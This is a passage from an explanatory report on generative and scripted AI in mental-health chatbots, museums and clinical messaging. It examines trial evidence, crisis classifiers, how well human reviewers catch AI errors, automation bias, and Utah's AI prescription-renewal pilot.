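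Woebot's perfect score may mean that its guardrails worked better than Therabot's, or the sample may have been too small to show a problem. If about half of the 210 participants had access to Therabot, they sent it roughly 26,000 messages, which gives about one correction per 2,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 2,207 replies would contain about one fault on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. The two teams also defined faults differently.

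The other participants got nothing, so the trial can't show that generated text caused the improvement. Some of the benefit could have come from daily prompts and from writing about one's problems, which a scripted program also offers. Scripted programs have had positive results too. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of earlier studies, describes a trial in which Woebot reduced depressive symptoms by 0.44 standard deviations more than a self-help e-book after two weeks. In another trial, four weeks of Woebot did no worse than group therapy led by a clinician. This second result is the best argument for scripts in this field, though the review gives no effect size for it.

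### What the reviews compare

The Woebot trial seems to be the only randomized comparison of scripted and generated text within the same mental-health product. Other trials compare one kind of program with a book, ordinary care or nothing, and reviewers then compare the average results. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this with nine studies of rule-based programs and six of programs built on language models. The rule-based programs couldn't generate their own text, so their output counts as scripted. The table shows how much more the programs' users improved than the comparison groups, in standard deviations.

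| Symptoms | Kind of program | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Rule-based | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression | Language model | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety | Rule-based | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety | Language model | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

These results don't justify choosing either language models or rule-based programs over the other, because the differences between them weren't statistically significant. Language models had better average effects, but their intervals run from considerable harm to a very large benefit. The only significant effect was that of rule-based programs on depression.

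The trials behind the averages also differ in what they compared the programs with. For anxiety, three of the five language-model studies used human care as the comparison, while most studies of rule-based programs used reading material or no treatment. Outperforming a counsellor is normally harder than outperforming a waiting list. Trial length also matters. Rule-based programs had almost no average effect on depression in trials shorter than four weeks (0.04) and a larger one in trials of four to eight weeks (0.38), although neither figure is significant. Four of the language-model studies on anxiety lasted less than four weeks, and the Woebot trial lasted two, so any of them may have ended too early to show the full effect.

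Other reviews reach different conclusions. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 trials with teenagers and young adults. They judged programs that retrieve existing answers more reliable and found the results for generative ones inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status* reports better results for generative models and attributes this to their ability to adapt to a user's emotional state. That explanation is plausible, but in the Woebot trial a program understood people much better without any visible gain in how they felt about it.

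The reviews disagree partly because they include different trials. Feng and colleagues left out every trial whose comparison group used another chatbot, which excludes the direct comparisons of scripted and generative programs that would show which works better. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* left out purely rule-based programs, so it can't compare the two kinds. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found ten eligible trials, only two of which tested generative programs. Their list doesn't include Therabot's trial, and a new search in August 2026 added no trials. They found a benefit for depression but not for anxiety, whereas Feng and colleagues found a benefit for both.

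*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared ChatMind, a generative app that leads users through a structured but unscripted form of brief therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in a three-week pilot trial. None of the 147 participants was in psychiatric treatment. On one of two depression scales, both chatbots beat no treatment, ChatMind by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. There were no significant differences between the two chatbots. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

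This result is mildly discouraging for developers who hope that a therapeutic structure around a model will make it more effective. But both programs produced live output, the groups were small, and people in the ChatGPT group were told to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot. For mild problems, developers don't currently have good evidence for choosing either scripts or generated text on effectiveness alone, so safety and cost should count for more.

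### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health shut the app down on 30 June 2025, eight years after launching it on Facebook Messenger. Darcy attributed the shutdown to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements rather than to the scripts (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also argued that AI is moving faster than the agency can regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025).

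HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) notes that in 2021 the FDA gave Woebot Health's program for postpartum depression a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up the review of promising devices. The company would still have had to prove that the product worked, because the designation isn't an approval.

Scripts make that proof easier in one respect, because patients can get exactly the text that was tested in the trial, while a language model may have changed by the time the results are in. But the company still has to pay for the trial, and in the meantime users can turn to general chatbots whose developers don't claim to treat anything. The closure therefore shows how hard it is to fund a regulated therapy product, not that fixed text failed to help people.

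### Fixed text at signs of crisis

Many developers combine scripted and live output. The model generates its own replies most of the time, but when a message suggests that the user is in danger, the software shows a fixed text with helpline numbers instead. Developers aim to use live output where fitting the reply to the user matters most, and scripted output where an unexpected sentence could do the most damage.

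In the Woebot trial, the danger classifier first checked every message a user typed. If it flagged a message, the software offered the user a list of helplines instead of sending the message to the model. ChatMind also redirected users to national helplines when it detected language about suicide or self-harm.

Fixed text is easy to get right, but a classifier still has to predict when to show it. In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 messages comes from someone in real danger, and the classifier flags 95% of these and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it correctly flags 95 and misses 5. It also flags 1,998 messages from people who are not in danger, so only about 1 in 22 alarms is real. Making the classifier more sensitive would miss fewer people but interrupt many more conversations.

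A false alarm can do harm as well. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) told the broadcaster KQED that she had typed "suicide" into Woebot because she feared she might one day have suicidal thoughts. She didn't want to die, but Woebot responded as if she were in immediate danger. She thought this could have made things worse if she hadn't already been through therapy. Darcy replied that Woebot was not meant for people with OCD and was not a crisis service. That is a reasonable limit on what the app promised, but a frightened user may not have read it.

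Missed cases are more dangerous and harder to study. For the Woebot trial, the people who labelled the classifier's training examples looked for "clear intent" to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of that kind. Someone who writes that his family would be better off without him has stated no clear intent, so the classifier could pass his message to the model. A classifier that reads messages one at a time may also miss a danger that becomes clear only over several days, as a user mentions losing his job, giving away his dog and sleeping badly.

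The trials provide little evidence about how often this happens because they mostly exclude the people at greatest risk. The Woebot trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. Even so, the classifier flagged at least one message from about a fifth of the participants. Campellone and colleagues don't report how many of these alarms were real, or how many people in danger the classifier missed. Du and colleagues also excluded people at risk of suicide from their review.

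Even when the program correctly detects a risk, it can't do much. A list of phone numbers helps only if the person calls one, and someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may feel rejected when the program replies with a standard notice. The staff who stepped in during the Therabot trial could at least respond to that particular person. Handing conversations to staff requires someone on duty whenever the program is running, which is expensive. It also depends on the same sort of classifier unless people read everything.

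Some developers have concluded that the hybrid isn't good enough. Joe Braidwood launched the therapy chatbot Yara AI in 2024 and closed it the next year (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). He wrote that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" (Behavioral Health Business, 2025, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*). His view carries some weight because he gave up his own product, but he offered it as a judgement rather than a trial result.

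If users are likely to tell a program about a crisis, its developer needs a plan for responding, even if the product isn't described as therapy. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes an app that people used like a therapist although it wasn't designed for suicide prevention, which worried its chief executive.

### Generated interpretation in museums

Mistakes in an art museum are rarely dangerous, so curators can give more weight to what visitors enjoy. They call the labels, audio tours and talks that explain the works "interpretation". For her master's thesis, *Generative AI in Art Museum Interpretation* (2026), Wada interviewed eight staff members at three American museums that use generative AI.

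The Dalí Museum in Florida went furthest with its installation Ask Dalí, which lets visitors talk to a generated version of the painter Salvador Dalí. It uses a voice model trained on his recordings, along with prompts that imitate his eccentric way of speaking. In Dimensions in Testimony, by contrast, the witness says only what he said on film. A staff member justified Ask Dalí by citing Dalí's interest in technology and in his own immortality, and said the aim was to "reimagine" him. Dalí performed a public character for most of his life, so an invented remark does less damage to his legacy than it would to a survivor's testimony. But a visitor who hears the voice explain a painting can't easily tell whether Dalí ever held that opinion.

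The museum deals with this by telling visitors that the answers are AI-generated and pointing them to its guides and audio tours. "We don't take (GenAI) at its word," one staff member said. In effect, the museum relies on its vetted interpretation to correct the live answers. This works for visitors who take a tour, but those who only talk to the installation don't hear the corrections.

Some other installations avoid the problem because they make no claims about art history. At the MIT Museum, visitors wrote poems with ChatGPT, taking turns adding lines. At the Dalí Museum, visitors described their dreams, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures on a shared wall. A strange line or picture isn't false, so staff mainly had to keep out offensive material. The Dalí Museum tested the image generator's filter beforehand and reported no problems.

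The museums kept people in charge of the wording of labels. A staff member at the Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco used a model to shorten curators' texts to the required length, but revised the results before using them. The museum also gave a model its guidelines for clear and inclusive labels and asked it to review a batch, but the review was "too literal" and missed nuances. A curator at the MIT Museum tried editing a generated text and gave up because it didn't sound like her museum's "curatorial voice". Visitors might not notice the difference, but she was unwilling to put the museum's name to wording she didn't recognize.

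The interviews cover only a few people at museums that had already chosen to use AI, and the thesis didn't measure what visitors learned. The interviews are more useful for showing what museums can afford. The San Francisco museums produce most of their audio tours only in English because they have no budget for other languages. AI translation and text-to-speech on the website cost them about $10 a month. Without machine translation, even an imperfect one, a visitor who reads only Korean would usually have no translation.

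Labels and tours don't change often, though, so the translation doesn't have to be live. A museum could have a model translate each text, pay a fluent speaker to correct it, and publish the corrected version. This would cost more than $10 a month, but the museum would pay for each text only once. It could start with the texts where a mistranslation would matter most, such as those about religion or war.

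## How many errors reviewers catch and which outputs they should see

A museum can have its riskiest translations corrected first and leave the rest for later. A hospital that uses AI to draft replies also has to choose which drafts a nurse should read, but new messages arrive every hour. The choice depends on how many mistakes she would find, how many she would add, and how long she would take.

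### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a share *p* of the drafts is faulty. The nurse catches a share *c* of the faulty drafts, which is her catch rate. She also spoils a share *f* of the good ones, for instance by changing a correct dose. The share of replies that reach patients with a fault is then:

released faults = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the nurse reviews 1,000 drafts, with invented values of *p* = 7%, *c* = 60% and *f* = 1%, she or he misses 28 of the 70 faulty drafts and spoils about 9 of the 930 good ones. About 37 patients therefore get a faulty reply, compared with 70 without review.

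To decide whether that improvement is worth her time, let *k* be the cost of reviewing one draft and *L* the average loss from one faulty reply, in the same units. Without review, the expected loss per draft is *pL*. With review, it is *k* plus *L* times the share of released faults. Review costs less overall if:

*p* > (*k* + *fL*) ÷ (*L*(*c* + *f*))

With *k* = 2 and *L* = 200, the threshold is 4 ÷ 122, or about 3.3%, so review is worthwhile when 7% of drafts are faulty. If the nurse catches only 20% of the faults, the threshold rises to 4 ÷ 42, or about 9.5%, and the same hospital would do better to send the drafts unread.

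Higher stakes lower the threshold, but only up to a point. Even if a faulty reply costs 20,000 instead of 200, the threshold for a nurse who catches 60% is still about 1.7%, because her own mistakes cost just as much. Below about 1.6%, she would add more faults than she removed, even if her time were free. For very dangerous messages, a hospital may therefore need a more careful reviewer or a specialist.

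Real hospitals would have trouble estimating any of these numbers, especially *p*. The obvious method, counting the faults that reviewers correct, leaves out the faults they miss. If 70 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the nurse catches 60% of them, the hospital sees 42 and concludes that 4.2% of drafts are faulty. If she catches 20%, it sees 14 and concludes that 1.4% are. Careless review therefore makes the model look more accurate and review look less necessary. Approval rates, such as the 74% in the LearnLM trial, have the same weakness.

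A second reader makes it possible to estimate how many faults there are in total. Suppose two nurses independently read the same 1,000 drafts. The first finds 42 faults and the second finds 35, including 21 of the first nurse's 42. The second nurse seems to find about half of all faults, so the total should be about 70. This estimate is probably too low, because both nurses are likely to overlook the same kinds of fault.

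### Errors planted in patient messages

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians caught errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

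On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 (65%) missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so many others must have edited a draft and left the error in it. An edit therefore doesn't prove that someone checked the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts.

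If reviewers catch one third of errors and the other invented numbers stay the same, the review threshold is about 5.8%. Review would still be worthwhile at *p* = 7%, but only narrowly.

The study was small, and the physicians may have been less careful because no patient could come to harm. They also had a draft for every message, so the results don't show how often they would have made the same mistakes writing alone. A doctor who doesn't know the current vaccination advice can't correct an outdated draft, but she might also have written the outdated advice herself. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain why only five of the 20 caught the error about the sick child, because doctors learn to recognize ketoacidosis.

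In practice, clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no response, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other pilots also used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

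Rejecting a draft keeps its errors from reaching the patient. But a doctor may reject one draft because it is too long and accept a shorter one with the wrong dose, so doctors who use few drafts don't necessarily catch a high share of the errors.

Review also takes more time than the promise of automation suggests. NYU researchers found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts could add editing work in some cases, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

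### Wrong advice in diagnostic studies

Studies of diagnosis differ widely on how readily experts accept a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the most alarming results, which come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The researchers told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was rating mammograms, but they had made up the ratings themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

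In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six written cases, and the other half received the advice without those errors.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists assessed cases with and without a model that was rarely wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer.

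| Task | How often the advice was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | With wrong advice, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones |
| Written cases | 3 of 6 | Average diagnostic score of 73%, compared with 85% among doctors whose advice had no planted errors |
| Lung tissue | 120 of 5,264 assessments | 12 harmful adoptions of a wrong answer |
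| Tumour cells | Not planted | 38 of 560 assessments changed from right to wrong, and 29 from wrong to right |

The results are hard to compare because the researchers divided by different totals. The 12 harmful adoptions in the lung trial are 0.2% of all assessments but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. A developer who wants to reassure a hospital will quote the first figure, but the second is more useful for predicting what will happen when the model makes a mistake. Subtracting the second figure from 100% doesn't give the share of errors caught, however, because some pathologists would have been wrong without the model too.

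Still, the lung pathologists resisted bad advice far better than the radiologists did. They could examine the image themselves, as they normally do to make a diagnosis. The radiologists had images too, but the researchers had designed the experiment to make them trust the advice. Everyday practice probably falls between the two. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of automated heart-trace readings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

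The experiments also show why a hospital can't rely on training or seniority alone. The doctors in Pakistan knew about AI's weaknesses, and the very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms when the advice was wrong.

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where crews sometimes trusted an automatic system over their own instruments. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) explains, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished in 2010 between complacency, which is relying on automated advice, and bias, which is adopting it without checking it independently. They attributed both to how people divide their attention. A nurse with forty messages will naturally focus on the ones where she expects problems, so she will give less attention to drafts that look finished.

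This suggests that a heavier workload would make her accept more errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. An expert in a hurry may accept a poor estimate that she would otherwise have adjusted.

Rare errors are a particular problem because the nurse seldom finds one when she looks. Biro and colleagues suggested that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a better model can lead to worse results. In the first example, 7% of drafts were faulty, the nurse caught 60% of the faults and about 37 faults reached patients. If a new model halved the faults to 3.5% but the nurse relaxed and caught only 10%, she would miss about 32 faults and spoil about 10 good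 drafts, so about 41 patients would get a faulty reply. The hospital would do better to send all 1,000 drafts unread, with 35 faults. The lung trial is some evidence against such a steep decline, since the pathologists remained fairly hard to mislead even though the model was wrong only 2.3% of the time.

Fluent text may make errors harder to catch. Reviewers are likely to look twice at a misspelled, rambling draft, but a language model usually writes its false statements as smoothly as its true ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but notes that the studies it covers didn't test it directly. There is better evidence that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The hospital can make checking easier by showing the patient's drug list and past diagnoses next to the draft, so that the nurse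 doesn't have to open four other screens.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians who use generative AI for documentation and found that they checked 70% of the drafted content on average. The share was lower among those who trusted the tools more and higher among those who had seen more errors. Some clinicians may sensibly have concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey results don't distinguish them from those who had simply stopped reading.

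Doctors don't always adopt what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish between notes by doctors who had the chatbot's report and notes by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring, but a test of automation bias needs cases where the model is wrong. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly right, doctors who copied them would have written much the same notes as doctors who thought for themselves.

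### The case for leaving the person out

If reviewers miss most errors and add some of their own, it may be better to remove the reviewers. The strongest general evidence for this is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

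The second comparison is demanding. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 70% of cases, a model alone in 85%, and the two together in 80%. The model has raised the doctor's accuracy by ten points, but patients would be better off with the model alone. To beat the model, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces when she overrules it. If she corrects 40 of its 150 mistakes in 1,000 cases but reverses 90 of its 850 correct answers, together they are right in 800 cases, or 80%.

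The average combines different results for different tasks. Combinations tended to do worse than the better partner alone when people had to choose among options, and better when they created something, such as a text. Combinations also tended to do better than either partner when the people alone outperformed the AI, presumably because those people knew when to ignore it. A reply to a patient involves both kinds of task, so a nurse may improve the explanation but make the decision about the tablets worse.

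Medical trials have repeatedly found that doctors don't get the full benefit of a good model. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only the usual resources, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

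Later trials found more benefit from combining doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes one in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes this pattern.

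These trials may overstate the model's ability, because someone has already written up each case with the facts that matter. The blood-pressure patient's message doesn't mention his stroke. A doctor can notice that something is missing and open his record or telephone him, but a trial with written cases doesn't measure that.

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) had 112 people look up the answers to nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants could question an assistant that retrieved passages from the manual, open the manual themselves, or do both, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. They did better than the assistant working alone, whether it used a small, medium or large model. The researchers note that the assistant alone got only one attempt at each question, while people could rephrase it and try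 again. A current system that searches several times before answering might close much of that gap.

Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. A doctor who corrects only one error in ten is still valuable if that error would have killed someone. In the formula, she would lower *L* but not raise *c* by much. So the case for removing the reviewer is good where the model has clearly outperformed the people who would check it, on the same kind of case and with the same information, and its remaining errors are mostly minor. Few hospitals have evidence that both conditions hold for patients' messages.

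### Trials of the remedies

A common proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs with ordinary people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they immediately got the advice with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, which could make those designs harder to introduce in a hospital.

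Evidence from experts is less encouraging. Everett and colleagues compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it second. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, but neither was reliably better than the AI alone. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also recorded an estimate before they saw the AI's, and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. Without those recorded estimates, though, nobody would have known that the experts had been right at first.

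Visible explanations and sources give reviewers something to check, but explanations don't always protect them from AI errors. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarizes, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had based its advice on didn't remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

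Citations can have the same effect. Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust fell among those who opened the sources. Links are therefore useful to a nurse who follows them but may be harmful if she doesn't. The hospital could show the relevant sentence from the Welsh page beside the draft, so that she sees the condition about several years of control without clicking.

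Another remedy is to plant known errors among the real drafts. Airports do something similar when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. No trial seems to have tested whether planting errors makes people review AI-written text more carefully. Clinicians who had seen more errors checked more, which hints that planted errors might help, but this may be because careful people notice more errors.

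Planting errors would be worthwhile just to measure the catch rate. If nurses catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40%, with a 95% margin of roughly 14 points either way. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, including omissions, or the estimate will be too high. If a nurse approves a planted error, the software must stop it from reaching a patient.

Requiring a written reason for each approval also hasn't been tested directly. The nearest evidence is a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their performance. Reviewers who had to type a reason forty times in a morning would be in a different situation, and would probably soon paste in "clinically appropriate" or let the model write the reason. Asking for a specific fact, such as the date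 of the patient's last blood-pressure reading, might work better because the nurse has to open the record to find it.

### Sending only some cases to a person

Applying the threshold formula to each kind of draft separately could also make better use of reviewers. Suppose the 1,000 drafts consist of 800 routine ones, of which 20 are faulty (2.5%), and 200 about changing a drug, of which 50 are faulty (25%). The overall rate is still 7%, but the routine drafts fall below the 3.3% threshold and the drug-change drafts are far above it.

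| What the nurse reviews | Her catch rate | Reviews | Faulty replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 70 |
| All drafts | 60% | 1,000 | about 37 |
| Only drafts about changing a drug | 60% | 200 | about 42 |
| The same drafts, with more time for each | 80% | 200 | about 32 |

If she checks only the 200 riskier drafts, about five more faulty replies go out than if she checks everything, but she does a fifth of the work. If she uses some of the time saved to read more carefully and catches 80%, fewer faults go out than under full review.

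A hospital can sort drafts with fixed rules, for example by deferring every message that mentions stopping a drug. It can also train a program to choose. Such *learned deferral*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, takes into account how good the person is as well as how uncertain the model is. In its simplest form, the system passes on a case if:

(model's chance of error − person's chance of error) × *L* > *k*

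With *k* = 2 and *L* = 200, the person's error rate has to be more than one percentage point lower than the model's. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of questions about drug interactions and the nurse on 10%. The system should pass these questions to her. Suppose also that the model is wrong on 30% of photographs of unusual rashes and the nurse on 35%. Passing these to her would increase errors, even though the model's confidence is lower for them, so they should go to a dermatologist.

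To learn this, the program needs many past cases with reliable answers and a record of the model's and the staff's decisions. Hospitals rarely have such data. The estimates also go out of date when the model changes or a new nurse starts. The model's stated confidence would be easier to use, but AMIE's confidence grew during its interviews whether or not it was right. A nurse who gets only the hard cases may also become slower or more tired, which changes the error rate the program relied on.

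Any form of selective review also needs random audits. If nobody reads the routine drafts, the hospital won't notice when their error rate rises from 2.5% to 10%. A large enough random sample would reveal the increase. If 1% of drafts are faulty and a perfect auditor reads 100, there is still a 37% chance that she finds nothing. With the catch rate from Biro's study, that chance is about 72%. Auditors should therefore get more time per draft than ordinary reviewers. Audits can't replace review of the risky drafts, because they normally come too late for the patients in the sample.

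### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a staged version of this idea with Doctronic, under terms set out in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The pilot began in January 2026 and covers 192 drugs, including many common blood-pressure tablets. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health, and then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose.

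Utah has since approved similar stages for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
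| A monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

A physician can stop a bad prescription before it goes out only in the first stage. The later stages are audits, so a patient may have taken the wrong tablets for days before anyone reads the case.

Accounts of the first stage differ. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Becker's Hospital Review reported the same. The agreement requires only 250 patients in total. With 192 drugs on the list, that averages little more than one patient per drug, so some drugs could reach the second stage before a physician has checked any of their renewals.

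The results from the first five months look fairly good. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out to about 65 recommended renewals that physicians questioned and 87 referrals they thought unnecessary. The state welcomes this caution and is in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

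Fierce Healthcare also reports that 97% of recommended renewals were found appropriate by either the first or a second physician. This figure is too generous because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If the system and the first physician overlooked the same drug interaction, the case counted as a success.

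Even the 91% measures only agreement, which automation bias can raise. The physicians work with Doctronic and see its system's recommendation when they review a case. As with g-AMIE, measuring the recommendation's influence would take a second group of physicians who decide the same cases without seeing it. The state has begun an independent review, which could include this comparison. Doctronic has also claimed that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, but according to its agreement with the state, that number comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, which are a different task.

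Nolla has to meet stricter conditions before its physicians review less. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says that the app and the physicians must agree in at least 95% of cases, and that the app must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug. The second condition sensibly focuses on the most harmful errors. But if only ten of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, an app that misses a quarter of hard stops on average would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

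The Doctronic pilot has been slow to leave its first stage. Physicians still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Because physicians had authorized every renewal, this is weak evidence about how safe unsupervised renewals would be.

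In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, but this addresses the objection only for the pilot's first stage.

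The board's point applies to the patient with normal blood pressure. The system could renew his tablets correctly every 90 days, and an auditor could approve each renewal, without anyone asking whether he still needs them. The agreement limits how many times he can renew before seeing a clinician, so how soon someone asks depends on the limit Utah sets.

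## Who is accountable when a person approves an AI output

Suppose a faulty reply leads the patient with normal blood pressure to stop his tablets, and he has a stroke. The hospital's records show that a nurse approved the reply at 11:42. His family and the hospital's managers will probably start with her, because hers is the only name on the message. Whether they should blame her depends on what she could have done when she approved the reply.

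To answer fairly for an AI output, the person who approves it needs to know the facts of the case or be able to find them. She also needs enough time to check the output, the competence to recognize a mistake, and the power to change the output or refuse to send it. If she lacks any of these, she can still explain what happened, which is part of accountability, but it is unfair to blame her for the result unless the lack was her own fault.

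Time is the easiest condition to measure. If a proper check takes two minutes, 40 drafts take 80 minutes. A hospital that allows the reviewer ten minutes gives her time to check five, so it has in effect decided to send the other 35 unchecked.

A reviewer's power to reject AI output is easy to overstate. Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that some American agencies let staff override a computer's risk score, but require a written justification and a supervisor's approval each time. Staff who agree with the score need neither. If a nurse had to justify every rejected draft in the same way, she could still reject drafts but would have a good reason not to.

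### Who meets the conditions in each design

| Person | Knows the case | Has time | Is competent | Can change or refuse the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of a stored answer | No | Yes, before use | Yes | Only before use |
| Nurse who writes with suggestions | If she opens the record | Usually, since she has to write anyway | Depends on the question | Yes |
| Nurse who approves drafts | If she opens the record | Depends on the queue | Depends on the question | Yes, if rejecting a draft is easy |
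| Doctor who interprets gathered material | Partly through the model's summary | Depends on the caseload | Yes | Yes, if she can contact the patient |

With answer selection, the writer can be held accountable only for the text. Sica, for example, may not know that a hospital uses his column. The hospital is accountable if a patient gets the wrong text or an outdated one, because it chose the collection, set the confidence threshold and decides when to withdraw old texts.

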